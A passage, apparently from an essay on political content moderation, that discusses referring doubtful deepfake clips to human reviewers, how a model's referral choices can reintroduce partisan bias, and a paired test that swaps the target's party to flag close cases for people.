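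Referring the case to people gives the loser somebody to appeal to, which matters because Americans have rated algorithms less legitimate than expert panels. But human review is slow, and a clip can reach most of its audience before a decision is made. The model's choice of which cases to refer can also reintroduce bias. If it refers 30% of the doubtful clips that attack Democrats and 10% of those that attack Republicans, and leaves up the rest, even a fair panel will take down more of the clips that attack Democrats. A paired test of such a model needs "refer" as a third possible answer.

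Whether a political clip is fabricated is a matter of fact, so a language model should answer plainly and give its evidence and degree of confidence. Whether a fabricated clip is fair comment is for the user to judge, so it is better for the model to set out the strongest case on each side without reporting which side each party takes. Removing a post is a more serious step, and in close cases a person should decide.

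A platform could use the paired test to find close cases. Before acting on a verdict, it would run the clip's description through the model several times with the target's real party and several times with the party reversed. If the verdict changed between the two versions more often than between repeats of the same version, the clip would go to a human reviewer. This would take a few extra runs per clip. The reviewer would have to separate cases in which the party alone changes the model's verdict from those, like the Talarico ad, in which the verdict ought to change because reversing the party also changes the facts.
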